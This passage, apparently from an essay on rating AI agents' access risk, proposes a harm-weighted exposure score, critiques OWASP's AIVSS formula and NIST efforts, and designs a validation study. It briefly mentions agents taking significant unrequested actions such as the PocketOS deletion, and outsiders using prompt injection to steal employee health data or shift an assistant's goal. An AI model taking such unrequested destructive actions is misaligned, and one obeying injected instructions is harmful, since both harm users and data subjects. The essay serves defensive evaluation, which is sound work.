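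Splitting can also make an agent look safer. Suppose someone replaced the theft of all 600 employees' answers with 600 separate thefts, each of moderate severity. B's worst outcome would drop from grave to serious, while E(R) would rise from 1,242 to 6,242. Readers who saw only one of these figures would think B had become safer or more dangerous, depending on which one they saw. Readers who saw both would suspect that someone had rewritten the list.

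This is the main reason to report a short profile rather than a single score. An entry for B might read as follows:

> The agent has four permissions. At worst, an outsider could use all four to steal the health answers of 600 named employees. Exposure is about 1,200 before controls and about 120 after, and staff bear almost all of it. Withdrawing the survey would reduce exposure most. B ranks above A under all four sets of weights.

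The count belongs in the profile because it is easy to update and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of severity. If the count doubles while E(R) stays the same, either the new items are harmless or nobody has yet worked out what they make possible.

Managers with hundreds of agents will still want to sort them by one number. The best candidate is the tier of the worst outcome still possible after controls, with E(R) ranking agents within the same tier. This works like NIST's high-water mark with a tie-breaker, so A could not rank above B, however many help pages it could reach.

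An access evaluation could account for time by using the weighted Privilege-Time Exposure in CreepScope, which multiplies each surplus permission's harm weight by how long the agent can reach it and adds up the results. A version for combinations of permissions would have to measure how long a whole sufficient set stays within reach.

### What existing instruments would need to change

The closest existing instrument is AIVSS, a scoring system for agentic AI from OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used software-security guidance. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 in March. It starts with a vulnerability's score under CVSS, the standard 0–10 scale for software flaws, and raises it according to the agent's characteristics:

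AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (F/10) × T] × M

The assessor scores each of ten factors, such as autonomy, tools and memory, as 0, 0.5 or 1, and F is the sum of those scores. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 if mitigation is weak or absent and 0.67 if it is strong.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal so that it gives inaccurate results. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, but F is 6.5, so the final score is 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 7.1. All ten worked examples score between 7.1 and 10, although their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4. Scores this close together don't help much in choosing which agent to review first.

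The factor for tools has little effect. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 7, going from read-only tools to broad control of cloud systems adds 0.29 points. Read-only tools score zero on this factor whether they read help pages or health records. The CVSS score does reflect the difference between those two kinds of data, because it includes the impact on confidentiality and OWASP tells assessors to consider every system a compromised agent could reach.

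To report harm-weighted exposure, AIVSS would have to start from an agent's permissions instead of a vulnerability. It would also have to drop an outcome from the score when tests show that a control blocks it. Strong mitigation now lowers a score by at most a third, so OWASP's example of tool misuse would fall only from 9.9 to 6.6 even if a control blocked it completely. OWASP calls this limit provisional and says it exists because no mitigation can fully eliminate the risk. OWASP also asks assessors to consider new risks that agents and tools might create together, but the formula has no term for combinations.

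Changes to the AIVSS formula can affect a score more than the choice of weights. Version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score with the agent's factors. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of an agent payment protocol, still used that version in August. In one of its calculations, a CVSS score of 8.9 becomes 6.3. Under version 0.8, the same flaw couldn't score below 8.9 without credit for mitigation. Anyone comparing AIVSS scores therefore has to check that they come from the same version.

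According to Yu and colleagues, the permission benchmark AuthBench tests whether coding agents understand least privilege, that is, whether they can infer the limits of the permissions they should have. An agent could infer those limits perfectly and still be dangerous, like the payroll agent described earlier. A benchmark of this kind would need to weight each unnecessary permission by the harm it allows and separately report the harm that necessary permissions allow. Ajar already weights unnecessary permissions by harm, but it gives necessary calls a weight of zero. It also weights calls one at a time, so two harmless-looking reads that together reveal names would add very little to its leakage score.

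The US government has not yet chosen a measure, so it could still adopt a good one. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports voluntary standards, shared protocols and research, and includes security evaluations meant partly for "consumer comparison". According to Executive Gov, a related concept paper covers how to identify agents, manage their access and audit them, and includes a request for ideas on limiting prompt injection. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, is the second post in a NIST series on agents' identity and authorisation.

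The first step of the procedure requires knowing which agent acted and with whose authority, but that doesn't show how much damage the agent could do. Consumers could compare agents only if NIST specified what counts as one permission, published a common list of outcomes with example severities, and required the same profile from every vendor. Otherwise vendors will probably advertise whichever count makes their product look best.

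Incident reports could help evaluators estimate how severe each harm is. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises developers of highly capable agents to collect evidence after an incident, notify the government and share information publicly. Its definition of a control incident covers only significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify, but a theft through prompt injection wouldn't. To help calibrate harm weights, reports on both kinds of incident would need to record the agent's permissions, the damage and who suffered it.

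### Problems in practice

Many companies don't know what their data contains, and a wrong label can distort the result badly. If someone classified B's health survey as a routine opinion poll, and every outcome involving it dropped by one tier, B's exposure would fall from 1,242 to 144. Evaluators can limit this distortion by putting unlabelled data in the worst plausible tier and reporting how much of the data is unlabelled. Using the worst tier also gives companies a reason to label their data. But if most of the data is unlabelled, nearly every agent's exposure will look grave, and for a while the count of what each agent can reach may be more informative.

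The totals also look more precise than they are. B's exposure is 59 or about a million depending on the weights, so the total can't be interpreted without them. OWASP tells users of its own scores to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, because both are critical, and not to average scores. Evaluators using E(R) should similarly round heavily, and they should name the outcomes that account for most of the total. If two agents' totals differ by less than a factor of two, evaluators should usually report a tie.

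A company that wants a lower score can relabel an irreversible action as reversible, or count a line in a prompt as a control. Relabelling is harder to hide if the profile reports changes in permissions and changes in labels separately. In the example of the misclassified survey, readers would see B's exposure fall by 1,098 with no change in its permissions, and would want to know why. Someone outside the team that runs the agent should assign the tiers, and a control should count only after a test in which the model misbehaves. A determined company could still cheat, but it could also easily lower a count by merging folders, which leaves less evidence.

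Harms that nobody lists are a more serious problem. Muruaga's proof that the system prevents prohibited combinations likewise holds only if the list of combinations is complete. Adding an outcome can raise E(R) but never lower it, so evaluators should present the figure as a minimum. They can also estimate how many outcomes are missing by having two teams write lists independently. If one team finds 20 outcomes, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the standard method for estimating animal populations gives a total of 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five are missing. The true number is probably higher, because colleagues tend to think of the same dangers.

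Past incidents can suggest outcomes that neither team would think of. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) holds 487 records of failures and attacks, and sorts 451 of them by mechanism using OWASP's list of ten risks for agents. An evaluator could go through the records for each mechanism and check whether the agent under review could do the same.

The evaluation also has to be repeated. OWASP recommends a new assessment after any material change to an agent's tools, models, memory or connections, after the threats change significantly, and at scheduled reviews. Software can compare the list of permissions every day and flag a rising count for closer review. A new model requires more thought because it can shrink sufficient sets. The evaluator needs to recheck only those sets, though, because the new model doesn't change how bad each outcome would be. A company with hundreds of agents could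 use the full procedure for those that handle sensitive data or take irreversible actions, and simple rules for the rest.

Finally, E(R) does not account for likelihood. Two agents with the same exposure may differ greatly in how easily an attacker can manipulate them, and a company with limited time should usually fix the one that is easier to manipulate first. The profile should therefore report an attack success rate separately from exposure. If a company multiplied the two and then replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Opus 5, which lowered the success rate from 5.5% to 2.0% in the test described earlier, the product would fall by 64%. The company might then relax its controls, although one successful attack could still expose all 600 people. Multiplying would be the right way to calculate expected losses if a company had reliable estimates of how often each outcome occurs, but few companies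 are likely to have them for agents.

### How to test whether the weights are worth the trouble

Yu and colleagues call for separate tests of whether the exposure they measure predicts unsafe effects. The same question applies to E(R), which takes much more work to calculate than a count. A study could answer it by calculating both E(R) and the count for many agents, then measuring how much damage each agent can do.

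Researchers could copy 600 sets of permissions from agents that companies use and recreate them in simulated offices with invented data. Getting companies to share these sets may be the hardest part. The researchers should add 200 artificial sets in which the number of permissions and their severity vary independently. If the number of permissions predicted damage in the real sets but not in the artificial ones, something else would explain the correlation, such as administrators' accounts having both more permissions and more harmful ones.

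The Agent Incident Registry could supply ideas for attacks, but it couldn't supply the sample. Its codes describe mechanisms rather than severity, some of its records are research demonstrations, and it leaves out agents that never caused an incident.

The researchers would test each set of permissions against the same 20 attacks and mistakes. The people who write them must not see the evaluators' lists of outcomes, or the study would test only harms the evaluators had already thought of. The researchers could use Muruaga's method of inserting the harmful calls directly, so that a model's resistance to manipulation doesn't affect the results. The tests should be cheap to run, as Owiredu-Ashley's were.

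The outcome measure would be damage, graded by three people who compare each simulated company before and after an attack. They would use a seven-level scale with written examples, and grade the damage to the company separately from the damage to everyone else. Models could do a first pass on the clear cases. The graders shouldn't know the agent's permissions, its count or the evaluators' severity tiers. Otherwise E(R) could match the grades only because the graders and evaluators used the same opinions about harm. The result for each agent would be the median grade of its most damaging run.

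The researchers would then calculate the rank correlation of the count, the weighted sum and E(R) with the agents' damage. They should fix the units, outcomes and weights in advance. With 600 agents and correlations of around 0.5, the 95% interval for the difference between two measures' correlations would extend roughly 0.08 on either side of the estimate.

The results would support using counts if, among the real agents, the whole interval showed E(R) ahead of the count by less than 0.1, or behind it. The 60 agents with the highest counts would also have to include about as many of the 60 most damaging agents as the 60 with the highest E(R) do. Companies could then reasonably use the count and use the time saved to fix what their agents can reach. If the weighted sum matched E(R) but the count did not, evaluators would need harm weights but could stop searching for combinations.
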